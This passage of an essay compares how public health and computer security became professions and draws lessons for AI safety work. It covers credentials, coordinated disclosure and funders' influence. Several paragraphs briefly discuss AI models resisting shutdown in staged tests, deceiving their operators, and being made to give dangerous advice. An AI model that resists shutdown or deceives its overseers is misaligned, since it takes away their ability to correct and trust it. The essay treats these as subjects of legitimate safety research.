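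The new American profession of public health had schools but never controlled who did the work. Its leaders could not agree on credentials, and too few people wanted the jobs. In 1947 a national placement service listed 688 vacancies and 164 candidates, so licensing seemed to have little point. Even in the 1970s, most employers did not care whether an applicant's program was accredited.

### The argument about lost allies

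*The exodus of public health* (Fairchild, Rosner and colleagues, 2010) argues that the field gave its authority away to medicine and other professions. Health reformers had been powerful because unions, housing groups and welfare organizations wanted many of the same things and could put pressure on politicians. Their successors presented themselves as neutral scientists, partly hoping to share medicine's growing prestige. They assumed that good evidence would persuade people by itself, and drifted away from their allies. They ended up with less prestige than doctors and no political base to make up for it.

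The new degrees also narrowed the field. Amy Fairchild told The Atlantic the attitude was "If you don't have a degree in public health, you're not public health." In its summary of the article, NCCDH, a Canadian center that studies the social causes of ill health, says public health professionals did little to stop medical specialists from redefining prevention as a clinical service that insurers would pay for.

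Doctors eventually took over even where engineers had been in charge. When the agency that is now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) became permanent in 1946, its director was an engineer and only seven of its 369 employees were physicians. From 1953 until at least 2019, every director was a physician, as Gelting, Chapra and colleagues (2019) found in *Back to the Future*.

After the Second World War, researchers paid more attention to personal habits such as drinking and lack of exercise, which suited companies that didn't want their products discussed. Tobacco companies gave money to public health schools, and the lead industry funded research on lead at Harvard and Johns Hopkins, much as drug companies later funded bioethicists.

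### Richer rivals and the Cold War

Public health also had powerful opponents who might have weakened it whatever its leaders did. In 1920 and 1921, doctors' organizations defeated a New York bill to fund local health centers because they feared that free care would take away paying patients. Their lobbying also ended a 1921 federal program that supported care for mothers and babies. The New York defeat came two or three years after the Johns Hopkins school opened, too early for the new professional training to be the main cause.

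Arguing that poverty caused disease was politically risky in the 1940s. In 1944 the US Surgeon General, Thomas Parran, drew up a plan to make health services available to everyone. The American Medical Association and its allies blocked most of it, and Parran lost his post. When he became dean of a new public health school in Pittsburgh, opponents called him a Communist, and the school's funders searched his old speeches before deciding that he was not one. Public health historian Merlin Chowkwanyun describes a 1950 editorial in the association's journal in which the director of the FBI warned of "communist germs" and asked doctors to send him information. Chowkwanyun sees such attacks as a lasting influence on American arguments about health care.

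Congress preferred to pay for medical research, which no one opposed. The National Institutes of Health had $180,000 to spend in 1945 and $400 million in 1960. Meanwhile, federal grants to the states for public health fell from $45 million in 1950 to $33 million in 1959. Public health schools survived by applying for research grants. Departments that won them hired more people, while those that trained local health workers stagnated. The dean at the University of North Carolina strongly supported practical training and sent every teacher and student into the field one day a week, but he could keep the program going for only two years. Between 1947 and 1957, the number of students at American schools of public health fell by half.

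Lawrence Gostin, a professor of public health law at Georgetown University, describes a wider change in *Law and the Public's Health*, an article in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. He writes that in the late 20th century, personal and economic freedom came to matter more in American politics than the health of the population.

These explanations account well for the timing of the decline, but they don't refute Fairchild and colleagues. In 1970, about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day, and the country soon had an Environmental Protection Agency and a Clean Air Act. Pressure from labor helped create two federal bodies for workplace safety. Public health reformers had once campaigned for clean surroundings and safe factories, but now other people won those laws, and most of the Public Health Service's engineers left for the new environmental agency. Popular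 support could therefore still produce laws, even in a country that had been through McCarthyism. The public also didn't share all of the profession's loss, because some of the profession's old causes did well without it.

### Britain admits only doctors

Britain had a national health service from 1948 and nothing quite like the American Medical Association's war on public health, yet its public health profession also lost its way. David Evans (2026), in *From medical officers of health to multidisciplinary public health specialists*, tells the story as a professional project in Larson's sense. (He is not the sociologist John Evans, who wrote about bioethics.)

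In 1970 the senior people in British public health were medical officers of health, doctors who ran large local government departments of social workers, sanitary inspectors and health visitors. Hospital doctors looked down on the medical officers, whose main qualification had a poor reputation. To raise standards, the medical officers and their academic colleagues founded a Faculty of Community Medicine in 1972, under the three Royal Colleges of Physicians.

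Some of the best researchers in the field were not doctors, and several of their medical colleagues wanted to admit them to the Faculty. Others feared that the Royal Colleges would then refuse to approve it. The founders restricted membership to doctors and promised to consider other people "at a later date".

In 1974 the government abolished the old posts and moved public health doctors into the National Health Service (NHS). They were now on the same pay scales as hospital consultants, but they lost their support staff, had no clear role, and could not call themselves consultants. Many retired early, and few young doctors wanted to replace them. A 1988 official report, written after deadly outbreaks of infection at two hospitals, said that some public health doctors had "simply failed to make the transition". The reorganization, rather than the Faculty's admission rule, caused these problems,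 but the rule kept out people who could have filled the gaps.

There were soon many more such people. About 200 health education officers moved into the NHS in 1974, and by the early 1990s there were around 1,000, many with master's degrees. Klim McPherson, a professor of public health without a medical degree, taught the Faculty's future members and advised it on science, but could not join. In 1991 the Faculty made such people honorary members, who paid a subscription but could not vote.

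In 1996 its members voted against letting non-doctors take even the first examination. They argued in public that only doctors could lead, but participants later said that the real motives were protectionism and fear of cheaper competition. A Labour government that disliked professional privileges came to power the next year, and in 1998 the members agreed to let non-doctors take the examination. In 2000 the health secretary, Alan Milburn, said it was time to "take public health out of the ghetto". The first 38 directors of public health who were not doctors took office in 2002.

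By 2021, 90% of local directors of public health in England came from outside medicine. That slightly overstates the change. Local councils took over public health from the NHS in 2013 and generally pay less, so a growing share of public health doctors work for the NHS and national agencies. About half the members of the Faculty of Public Health are doctors.

The founders of 1972 restricted membership before most of the people they would exclude had entered the field, so only a few academics objected. Twenty years later there were hundreds of qualified outsiders, but the people who could change the rule were the ones it protected, and they changed it only under government pressure. AI safety is younger now than British public health was then, and nobody knows which skills it will need most in ten years. If an association required a doctorate in machine learning today, for instance, a promise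 to reconsider later would not be worth much, because the members protected by the rule would decide whether to admit the psychologists, auditors or security specialists who turned out to be just as useful.

After the profession opened to people who weren't doctors, it still had a boundary, but lower down, between specialists and ordinary practitioners. The newcomers had accepted the doctors' model of long training, examinations and a register. Of an estimated 10,000 to 15,000 practitioners in Britain, only 500 to 600 have joined the voluntary register. Some councils now employ unregistered "public health specialists" at lower salaries, more or less as the doctors had predicted. David Evans also notes that nobody in this supposedly evidence-based profession has presented evidence that registering public health specialists protects the public.

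### The dispute over advocacy

If public health lost power by leaving politics, it might regain some by returning. Fairchild and colleagues want public health professionals to find allies and use their science to build support for social change. But Gostin warned in 2008 that the field gets its credibility from science, and that if it goes too far into advocacy "it may lose the appearance of objectivity". Slate (2022) quoted this warning during the pandemic. Gostin also warned that the field will seem to lack vision if it defines its job too narrowly and will be accused of overreach if it defines it too broadly.

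In a reply to a critic named Epstein, Gostin and a Georgetown colleague wrote that health policy requires political and moral choices, and that people should make those choices openly. Gostin's disagreement with Fairchild is therefore about how far health professionals should campaign. Fairchild would go further because officials have to act while the evidence is still changing, so they always rely on values as well. When they claim only to follow the science, they hide those values and lose the chance to defend them.

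British specialists have had the same argument, and *Public health professionals delivering better health for all* (Tahzib, 2022) reports several of their views. Michael Marmot, who studies the social causes of illness, says that nobody can make health more equal without confronting politics. The legal scholar John Coggon agrees that public health is political by nature, but gives three reasons for restraint: health professionals may lack expertise in politics, nobody elected them, and a partisan reputation could do damage. The first two reasons resemble Salloch's objection to German doctors who ruled on assisted suicide, and they apply even if advocacy does not reduce trust in the field.

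### The backlash after COVID-19

The pandemic was a rough test of Gostin's warning. In 2020 people applauded health workers from their doorsteps, but by 2021 some public health practitioners were receiving abuse and death threats for recommending masks and vaccines.

American legislators went further. By September 2021, at least 16 states had limited health officials' power to order masks, quarantine or isolation (Health Policy Institute of Ohio, *More than half of states have rolled back public health powers*, 2021). New limits on emergency orders took effect in 21 states between January 2021 and May 2022 (Moran-McCabe and Baumle, *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders*, 2022). The limits have lasted. In June 2026, Michigan Public's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* reported that more than half of the states had changed their public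 health powers and many had weakened them. At least 15 laws in 11 states made it harder to declare a health emergency, according to a version of the report from the Buffalo broadcaster BTPM (2026). The Trump administration has also cut the CDC's budget and staff and given political appointees closer control over it. Gostin told Michigan Public that the country was "in a much weaker position" to handle an emergency than before COVID-19.

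Judges were more divided. *Reclaiming public health authority* found that most state courts continued to interpret health powers broadly, but the supreme courts of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin ruled that officials had exceeded theirs.

Legislators were mostly reacting to orders about masks, vaccines and closures. Those orders are uses of legal power, and an official can issue them without campaigning for anything. So the backlash does not clearly confirm Gostin's fear, although he now describes a national story about "overreaching government". The CDC had not been acting like a reform movement either. In May 2021 its director told Americans, "Your health is in your own hands," but the agency's caution about politics did not protect it from the backlash. We would need something closer to an experiment to separate the effect of advocacy from the effect of unpopular orders, such as the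 experiments on scientists who take political positions.

The case for allies is also weaker in Republican states, where the backlash was strongest. The pandemic showed again why the old reformers cared about working conditions, because people without paid sick leave could not afford to isolate. A profession that had campaigned with unions for sick leave might have had more defenders in 2021. But in Republican states, an alliance with unions and housing activists could have made health officials look more partisan, so they would have needed allies on the right as well.

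These laws are also an imperfect measure of public trust, because they show what legislators wanted. Many voters may have kept trusting their local health department in states that passed these laws, or stopped trusting it in states that didn't.

### Better evidence and borrowed power

Public health gained most in rigor. In the mid-20th century, epidemiologists developed ways to find the causes of diseases that take decades to appear, and used them to show that smoking causes lung cancer and heart disease. Doctors came to depend on the same statistical methods to test new treatments. These methods required long training, and the old alliance of reformers would probably not have produced them. But the schools applied them mainly to questions that grants would pay for. At Johns Hopkins in the 1950s, a faculty committee listed the research most relevant to the country's health, including studies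 of the social causes of illness. It then opposed any large expansion into those areas that would change the school's basic science program.

Becoming a profession had a mixed effect on public health's independence. From 1935, federal law required states to set minimum qualifications for health staff paid with federal money, which made it harder to give jobs to political friends. Schools of public health, however, went from depending on one patron to depending on another, the federal government. When President Nixon proposed ending federal support for them in 1973, the leading schools wondered whether they would survive. In 1976, a commission asked whether the schools had become so dependent on federal money that they "no longer control their own destiny".

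Influence is the hardest to judge. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 45% in 1962 to 25% in 1992. Brandt and Gardner credit public health campaigns, doctors and changing social habits, but don't estimate how much each contributed. A program of the Indian Health Service shows that the older mix of skills could still work. Since 1959 its engineers have built water and sewage systems with Native American communities, whose rates of stomach and bowel disease have fallen sharply. The program has depended on steady funding from Congress, including nearly $1 billion between 2007 and 2016.

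Health officials have the legal power to give orders, which AI safety researchers mostly lack. Since 2021 many state legislatures have taken back some of that power, and the officials' doctorates and good evidence did not prevent it. President Trump similarly rescinded his predecessor's order on AI.

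## What did computer security gain and lose when hackers became professionals?

Computer security protects computers, networks and data from people who want to break in, steal or spy. Some of its best-known experts started as hackers, who explored other people's computer systems for fun or status, often without permission. They lacked the legal powers of health officials and the credentials of doctors. In the early 1990s prominent computer scientists compared hiring hackers to hiring burglars as bank guards, but by the early 2000s Microsoft was hiring them.

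Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* (2022) uses archives and dozens of interviews to trace how hackers became professionals. In its account, hackers won their standing by publishing proof that software was unsafe and by changing their public image.

### Flaws that companies called theoretical

In the 1980s hackers mostly shared what they knew within small groups. After a wave of arrests in the mid-1990s, some began to publish it. A hacker who found a flaw would first tell the company that made the software. Goerzen and Coleman write in *Hacking Security* that the company would often dismiss the flaw as "theoretical" and tell its customers that the only danger came from hackers.

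Hackers could already publish security flaws on Bugtraq, a public mailing list that Scott Chasin had founded in 1993. Official warnings came from a response center at Carnegie Mellon University, which processed each report before releasing it and sometimes left out so much that the warning was vague. Bugtraq had no moderator until 1995. Hackers discussed flaws there with programmers, system administrators and people writing from NASA addresses, and posted all the details, a practice known as full disclosure. Its supporters argued that criminals already knew about many of the flaws, so the people defending computers needed to know too. Opponents replied that full disclosure helped attackers, and that using it to pressure companies was close to extortion.

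Microsoft became the main target. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, which Microsoft was marketing as a more secure alternative to Unix. Most security specialists agreed that the tool exploited a flaw, but Microsoft denied that there was one. The L0pht, a hacker group in Boston whose slogan was "make the theoretical practical", released its own password tool. Another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, then published Back Orifice, a program that let even people without technical skills take control of someone else's Windows computer. The group wanted news coverage as much as technical results, and it invited the public to judge whether the hackers or Microsoft had behaved worse.

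Some of the same people were also talking to the companies they criticized. In July 1997 Microsoft employees met three of their harshest critics for dinner in Las Vegas. One called the dinner a good first effort. Another, the L0pht's frontman Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, said he had almost walked out after seven minutes, and within weeks the L0pht was attacking Windows again. Zatko went on to meet executives and elected officials. He and others promoted the idea of "white hat" hackers, who look for weaknesses to fix them, as opposed to malicious "black hats". The groups that released attack tools may have made the hackers who attended meetings look reasonable, which would be a radical flank effect, although the L0pht both released tools and attended meetings.

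In 2000 the L0pht merged with a new security company, @stake. Two years later Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's "highest priority", and the company hired hackers to help lead the work. Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* reports that a member of the L0pht described the new policy as "If you can't beat them, hire them".

The hackers probably deserve only part of the credit. Online shopping was growing, the Clinton administration feared an attack on the country's infrastructure, and the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, brought more money into security. Goerzen and Coleman reply that hackers could take advantage of these events only because they had already made themselves credible. That is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from the hackers' own recollections, including the claim that Microsoft stonewalled them.

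### Coordinated disclosure

Hackers and companies eventually agreed on a procedure called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it only after the company has fixed it. If the company does not take the report seriously, the finder may publish anyway. Customers are safer than under full disclosure because they usually get the fix before criminals get the details. The company still has a reason to hurry because outside researchers can publish without its permission.

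The procedure works only if the company has a way to receive reports. In a survey for Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026), 65% of hackers said they had kept a flaw to themselves because there was no clear way to report it. Bugcrowd runs reporting programs for companies, so it benefits from this finding.

Many companies now also offer "bug bounties", payments for reported flaws. Outsiders can earn money this way without joining a company's staff, but according to earlier research cited in *The Practices and Politics of Cybersecurity Expertise* (Slayton, Muller and colleagues, 2024), bounties turn hackers into gig workers with insecure incomes.

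### Would the same method work for AI?

The hackers' method worked because their claims were easy to prove. Allison did not need a laboratory, a degree or Microsoft's help. Anyone with the right access to a Windows NT machine could run his tool and see the result, so customers did not have to decide whether to trust him or Microsoft. Journalists could understand what had happened, and Microsoft's customers, who were the people at risk, could complain or buy something else. Rebecca Slayton, a historian of computing at Cornell University, points out a paradox in this kind of authority. Human Centered's *The Shadow of Cybersecurity Expertise* summarizes her point that security experts establish themselves by revealing weaknesses in the things they are supposed to protect.

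Some AI risks are as easy to demonstrate. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice that its maker says it will refuse to give, anyone with an account can show this, and others can check it within minutes. But a researcher who does this is in a weaker position than Allison, who could test Windows on his own computer. The leading AI models mostly run on their makers' computers, and a company can close the account of someone who embarrasses it. Models that people can download and run themselves don't have this problem, but their makers can't recall flawed copies.

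Publication can also do more lasting harm in AI than in computer security. A password tool becomes less useful once customers install the repair, but instructions for making a biological weapon stay dangerous after the company fixes the chatbot that wrote them. A researcher who obtains such instructions should show them only to the company and perhaps a government. The public then has to trust someone else's account of what happened, which the hackers had avoided by publishing.

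The method works worst for loss of control, the risk that worries many people in AI safety most, because a complete demonstration would be the disaster itself. Researchers can stage a small version, for example by testing whether a model tries to stop people from shutting it down. The company can answer that the situation was artificial and that its product would never behave that way in ordinary use. This is the old reply that the flaw is theoretical, and it is harder to refute here because the test really is artificial. People outside the company may also be unable to use the model.

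Even a convincing demonstration of a flaw in an AI model might not lead to a repair. Microsoft's programmers generally knew how to fix a flaw once they accepted it existed. But if a test shows that a model deceives its operators, its developers may be able to stop the behavior in that test without knowing whether they have removed the cause. Coordinated disclosure is designed for flaws that the company can fix before a deadline. For some AI flaws, the only reliable remedy may be to stop using the model, which a company will resist much more than a software update.

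AI safety can copy the hackers where the danger is misuse of a product that people can test. To address loss of control, outsiders would need a guaranteed right to examine unreleased models, and public embarrassment alone is unlikely to win them that right.

### What the hired hackers left alone

Goerzen and Coleman think the hackers "lost their oppositional edge" as they took jobs in industry. Coleman said on a podcast by the security company Synack that hackers who are no longer willing to speak up cannot bring about change. Neither she nor Goerzen measured this decline. Part of it has an innocent explanation, since hackers had less reason to shame Microsoft once it was fixing its flaws.

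Their evidence is better on the problems that the new professionals did not work on. In 2019 Alex Stamos, who had worked at @stake and later been Facebook's chief security officer, gave the main speech at a conference of security researchers. He showed a triangle, drawn as an illustration and not from measurements, with a small tip labeled "InfoSec" (information security) and a wide base labeled "Abuse". He defined abuse as using a product in a way that is technically correct but hurts people, as when a man uses social media to hound a former girlfriend. Stamos said that the vast majority of people harmed by technology are victims of abuse, but that everyone in the room had devoted their careers to information security.

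Goerzen and Coleman's example is the attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. The gunman, who killed 51 people, broadcast the first 17 minutes live on Facebook. Facebook's product worked as its engineers had built it to, so he did not have to break into anything. Goerzen and Coleman argue that some abuse comes from the business model, since a company that sells advertising wants people to share whatever holds their attention. Companies don't generally pay their security staff to report flaws in the business model.

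One participant, Shostack, disputes part of this history. In *Wearing Many Hats*, a blog post about the report, he recalls that the "cypherpunks", activists who promoted encryption, were already working on government surveillance in the mid-1990s, and that many hackers belonged to both groups. He calls his objection a nit, but it affects the explanation for the field's narrowness. If hackers already cared about wider dangers, the field was probably narrow more because of what employers would pay for than because of what hackers knew.

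AI companies could narrow safety work in the same way. An employee whose job is to find cases where a model breaks its rules may do that well without ever asking what happens when millions of people use the model as the company intended.

### The people who stayed outside

Some critics objected to the security industry itself. In 1999 the security researcher Marcus Ranum complained that former "bad guys" now sold their services for $400 an hour. He advised anyone reading about a shocking new flaw to check whether the person announcing it also sold the solution. In 2001 a group of hackers took up his complaint under the name "anti-security" and called for an end to full disclosure. They said disclosure handed weapons to unskilled attackers, whose attacks then helped security companies find customers. One member admitted two years later that some of them had also wanted to keep the flaws for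 their own use. In 2002 hackers in a more aggressive campaign broke into the accounts of white hats and published their emails, which drew attention away from Ranum's argument.

Citizen Lab took a more constructive course. A researcher at the University of Toronto, partly inspired by the Cult of the Dead Cow, founded it in 2001 to use the methods of computer security on behalf of activists and other civil groups. Its investigators came to suspect that private companies were selling hacking tools to governments that abused human rights. In 2015 an anonymous hacker stole and published the files of one such company, Hacking Team. The files, which became public only through this crime, largely confirmed suspicions that the company had supplied repressive governments in Sudan, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and elsewhere.

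Outsiders have found legal ways to expose abuse too. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica showed that Facebook's advertising system let landlords and other advertisers hide housing ads from certain groups of people. In 2019 the computer scientist Jeanna Matthews and her colleagues analyzed DNA-testing software that prosecutors used in criminal trials and found that it tended to produce false matches. These demonstrations were much like Allison's, but they exposed harms that a company's own security team would not usually look for.

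### Certificates from the auditors

Computing associations, not hackers, created the field's main credential. In the mid-1980s William Murray, a leader among the auditors of computer systems, suggested a certificate modeled on the one for public accountants, to separate professionals from amateurs, by which he meant hackers. According to Slayton's *The Paradoxical Authority of the Certified Ethical Hacker*, several associations set up a certifying body in 1989, and in 1994 it introduced the Certified Information Systems Security Professional, or CISSP. Candidates pass an examination and swear to follow a code of ethics. Employers used the certificate as a sign that a technically gifted person would behave well in a business.

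Other organizations soon sold their own certificates, and by late 2003 a trade magazine counted 76. One of them, the Certified Ethical Hacker, came from training companies that saw a market. Its best-known holder is Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents from the National Security Agency in 2013. The certificate's founders responded that holders had to obey a code of ethics, and that only one had previously lost the certificate for disclosing confidential information. Slayton (2025) explained in a later talk, *Certifying Cybersecurity Experts*, that governments paid for training and created demand for certificates but never gave any one organization the authority to issue them. Computer security therefore has a market in credentials but no body like a medical board.

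There is little evidence that the certificates identify good workers. *From C++ to Conscientiousness* (Dreibelbis, 2019) compared the certifications of 139 security employees with supervisors' ratings of their work. Performance was related to problem-solving skill and conscientiousness, but not to certifications. The sample was small and covered several kinds of job. It also included only people who already had the job, so a certificate might still help employers screen out very weak applicants.

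Weak examinations may explain the result. Morris, Spires and colleagues (2024) looked at 339 security certifications for a US government education program and found that fewer than 10% tested whether candidates could do a practical task. Most used multiple-choice questions. In 2005, Zatko similarly complained that certification courses taught only techniques that were already well known.

Certificates are more popular with the people who hold them. In ISC2's *The Value of Cybersecurity Certifications* (2026), 67% of 1,533 certified professionals said that certificates not tied to one company's products had been very important for their careers. ISC2 sells the CISSP certificate, and it surveyed only people who had paid for a certificate. Certificates may help people's careers, as the survey suggests, but they can do that without making computers safer.

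### Britain's chartered titles

Britain has tried to put one body in charge of the security profession. The government called for such a profession in its 2016 national strategy, and the UK Cyber Security Council received a Royal Charter in 2022, as teiss reports. The charter lets the council award professional titles such as "Chartered", which engineers and accountants have long had. In April 2026 the council added a fourth title, for people seeking their first job (Salivio, *UK cyber council launches title for first-time entrants*, 2026).

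Few people have joined the UK Cyber Security Council's register. The Council's *Trustee Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2025* records 386 additions that year, up from 231 the year before. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* estimates that about 143,000 people work in the field, so the register gained roughly one person for every 370 workers. Two government schemes helped 306 people pay for their registration. Most of the Council's income came from a shrinking government grant, and its trustees warned that the Council might struggle to continue if its commercial income did not grow.

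The Council wants registration to become compulsory for everyone in the field. In January 2026 The Cyber Scheme (2026), one of the organizations that assess candidates for the titles, proposed a milder step to Parliament, which was to amend a security bill so that regulated organizations would have to "have regard to" the titles. Employers who spoke to the government's researchers liked the clear career paths, but worried that the standards might duplicate existing qualifications and make people specialize too early. There is no evidence yet on whether chartered specialists do better work.

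### Employment without a profession

Hackers became professionals only in the everyday sense that companies paid them. They did not gain control over who could do the work, and no law required companies to employ hackers or accept their refusals. In Freidson's terms, they gave up the freedom of amateurs and came under the control of management. That control explains their loss of independence better than the certificates do, since the CISSP had existed for eight years when Gates made security a priority, and the L0pht had never needed it. The CISSP's code tells holders to report unlawful activity, but selling a product that is easy to abuse is usually legal.

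Security researchers kept their independence better when they could publish without an employer's approval. Coordinated disclosure protects some of that freedom, even for people without credentials, because someone who finds a flaw in a company's product but doesn't work there can still publish it if the company does nothing. Citizen Lab has this freedom because it belongs to a university and does not sell security products.

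Full disclosure made the field rigorous about technical flaws, because anyone could test a claim on Bugtraq by running the code, whatever they thought of the person who posted it. Coordinated disclosure keeps this check but delays it. However, running the code shows only that a flaw exists, not how much people should worry about it. Ranum's warning about people who sell the solution applies to that judgment. Computer security has no equally simple test for abuse.

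Of the three fields, computer security influenced companies the fastest. Within five years of Allison releasing his tool, Microsoft, the world's largest software company, had publicly changed its priorities, without a new licensing law or a mass movement. But this influence was mostly limited to technical flaws. Fixing those flaws helped Microsoft sell software, while addressing abuse may require a company to give up revenue. Many AI safety measures would also require this.

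### The National Research Council's test

The US Department of Homeland Security sponsored a study of whether computer security should become a profession. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, held three workshops and heard "almost every imaginable point of view". Its report, *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce* (2013), concluded that the field as a whole was not ready. The field contained too many different occupations, and its technologies and threats were changing too fast to risk the rigid rules that usually come with professional status.

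Licensing seemed especially premature. A licensed civil engineer can say with some certainty that a bridge will stand under stated conditions. The National Research Council found no equivalent knowledge for software security, where the engineer also faces intelligent opponents who keep looking for new ways to break in.

The committee proposed two preconditions for turning any single occupation into a profession:

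1. The occupation is well defined. It has reasonably stable knowledge, duties and boundaries, a clear career path, and agreed ethical standards. It need not have all of these, but the more it has, the readier it is.
2. There is credible evidence of a deficiency among its workers, such as poor skills, doubtful legitimacy or a lack of accountability, and a compelling argument that the proposed measure would fix it.

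An occupation that meets both still has to pass three tests. The benefits of professionalizing must outweigh the loss of workers whom the new requirements keep out. The extra information about job candidates must be worth the risk of false certainty about who is best. And the benefits of a standard must outweigh the danger that it will be out of date when it appears, or will discourage people from learning anything beyond it.

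The National Research Council found a compelling and widely accepted case for professionalizing only one occupation in computer security: digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from computers for use in court. Legal procedure defines the work narrowly, and examiners can take a new test as accepted techniques change. Federal agencies still disagreed about certification. One wanted all its examiners certified so that courts would believe them. Another discouraged certification because a good examiner might fail a test, and a defense lawyer could then bring up the failure at trial.

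Some experts who had earlier written a report on the shortage of skilled security workers thought the committee was too cautious. They wrote in FedTech (2014) that the committee's conclusion had surprised and dismayed them. They had wanted the government to define specialties and certifications and to lead by example. A report from Salve Regina University proposed a national association like those of American doctors and lawyers. More than a decade later, the United States still has no such authority over security workers, so we don't know whether one would have helped. But Dreibelbis's results and the slow growth of the British register suggest that the committee was right to ask for evidence first.

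### Four jobs in AI safety

The committee warned against applying one set of requirements to distinct occupations, and AI safety contains several. Besides model evaluators and auditors, it has alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, and policy advocates, who try to change laws and company decisions. The committee did not consider any of these jobs, so the answers below are judgments, and people in the field could reasonably dispute some of them.

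| Test | Model evaluator | Auditor | Alignment researcher | Policy advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the work well defined? | Partly. The duty is clear, but the methods keep changing. | Mostly, if the company has written procedures to check. | No. Researchers disagree about which problems matter. | No. The work overlaps with ordinary politics. |
| Is there a deficiency that a credential could fix? | Probably accountability, because managers can overrule evaluators. | Probably accountability, because clients choose and pay their auditors. | None that a credential would clearly fix. | Perhaps undisclosed funding, but disclosure rules would fix that better. |
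| Would it keep out too many people? | Yes, if it required a long degree. | Less so. Auditors from other fields could retrain. | Yes. Newcomers from other fields bring new ideas. | Yes. Citizens should not need permission to campaign. |
| How great is the risk of false certainty? | High. People may take a certified evaluator's approval as proof of safety. | Moderate. A company can follow its procedures and still build a dangerous model. | High. Nobody knows which skills will solve the problem. | High. A certificate cannot show that a policy is wise. |
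| Would the standard go out of date? | Quickly for test methods, slowly for duties such as reporting every result. | Slowly for auditing methods, faster for technical knowledge. | Quickly. | Quickly for policy proposals. |

Auditing comes closest to meeting the committee's criteria, and evaluation could meet them in part. The argument for both rests mostly on a lack of accountability, which the committee accepted as a deficiency. But the committee also required credible evidence, and the evaluator whose manager tells her to approve a model by Friday is hypothetical. Supporters of a credential should collect real cases, for example by surveying evaluators about how often a manager has shortened a test or changed its conclusion.

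A credential for evaluators could cover duties and leave out most techniques. An association might require its members to record every test they ran, disclose who paid them, and refuse to sign conclusions that the results do not support. These rules would still make sense after the tests changed. If the association also wanted to examine skill, experience with security certificates is a reason to have candidates look for hidden faults in a model rather than answer multiple-choice questions.

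Alignment researchers meet almost none of the criteria, so an entrance examination would do more harm than good. They could still adopt a code of conduct, which the committee considered a generally positive step with few drawbacks. But the committee worried that strict codes in computer security might exclude former black hats, who had broken the rules but knew a great deal about how attacks work. Likewise, some of the people best at making AI systems misbehave probably learned by violating a company's terms of use, and a code for AI safety should not exclude them for that alone.

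Courts had already settled what a digital forensics examiner had to prove, so certifiers knew what to test. Under Sharma's plan for licensing AI engineers, the law would create the license first, and a board would write the standards afterward. The forensics example suggests that the reverse order may be better for AI evaluators. Lawmakers would first decide what evidence a company must produce before it releases a model, and the job of producing that evidence would then be stable enough to certify.

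## Can people who work on AI safety be independent of AI companies and funders?

A rule that requires an evaluator to report every test she ran helps only if she can withstand pressure to break it. That depends on who pays her, who can dismiss her, who gives her access to the models, and who can discipline her for bad work. Pay, dismissal and access can be used to pressure her, but discipline can help her resist, because she has a reason to refuse to sign a false report if she could lose her credential for it.

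| Worker | Who pays? | Who can dismiss? | Who grants access to the models? | Who can discipline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety researcher | The AI company, partly in shares | Her manager | Her employer | Only her employer |
| Outside evaluator | Donors, or the company she tests | Her own organization; the company can also stop working with it | The company she tests | Only her employer |
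| Government institute's scientist | Taxpayers | The institute; ministers can also redirect or close it | Mostly the companies, by voluntary agreement | The civil service |
| Academic | A university and grants | The university, with difficulty if she has tenure | The companies, except for models anyone can download | Her university and journals |
| Campaign organizer | A few large donors and some small ones | The group's leaders | Nobody; she uses public products | The group |

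Nearly everyone in the table depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models. A tenured professor can criticize the companies without risking her salary, but she may have to work with models that anyone can download. Some companies support that work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's own platform. Government scientists depend on who wins elections. In 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of the American AI Safety Institute, and the British government did the same to its institute.

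### Many employers, few donors

AI companies employ a minority of the field. In McAleese's headcount for 2025, Anthropic had 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, for a total of 90 out of about 600, or 15%. Britain's AI Security Institute had 50, more than any company. McAleese based the company figures on published research and said they might be too low, and one reader thought DeepMind's team already had more than 40 people. Even if the four companies employed three times as many as he counted, their share would be about a third.

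The money is much more concentrated. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of grantmakers, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025, or 72% of the roughly $566 million from all the funders on the list. That total leaves out most government and company spending and counts some grants twice. Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund's estimates for 2026 put Coefficient's share at a little over half. The second-largest funder would be the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

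A group that loses Coefficient's support can apply to other grantmakers, but Moskovitz may fund those too. He supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in its main round of 2026. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, supplied the rest. Both men are backing the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaker that expects to distribute about $45 million. Different people choose the grants at each organization, which gives applicants some protection, but Moskovitz could stop funding all three.

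Some groups have reduced their dependence on any one funder by raising money from several. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, raised over $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The others included a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

Funders can also stop supporting people because of what they say. On October 3, 2026, SFF withdrew a recommended grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth, three days after announcing it, because of public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The dispute may have had nothing to do with safety research, but someone who lives on grants usually has none of an employee's legal protections when a funder withdraws a grant.

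### What Anthropic's listing changed

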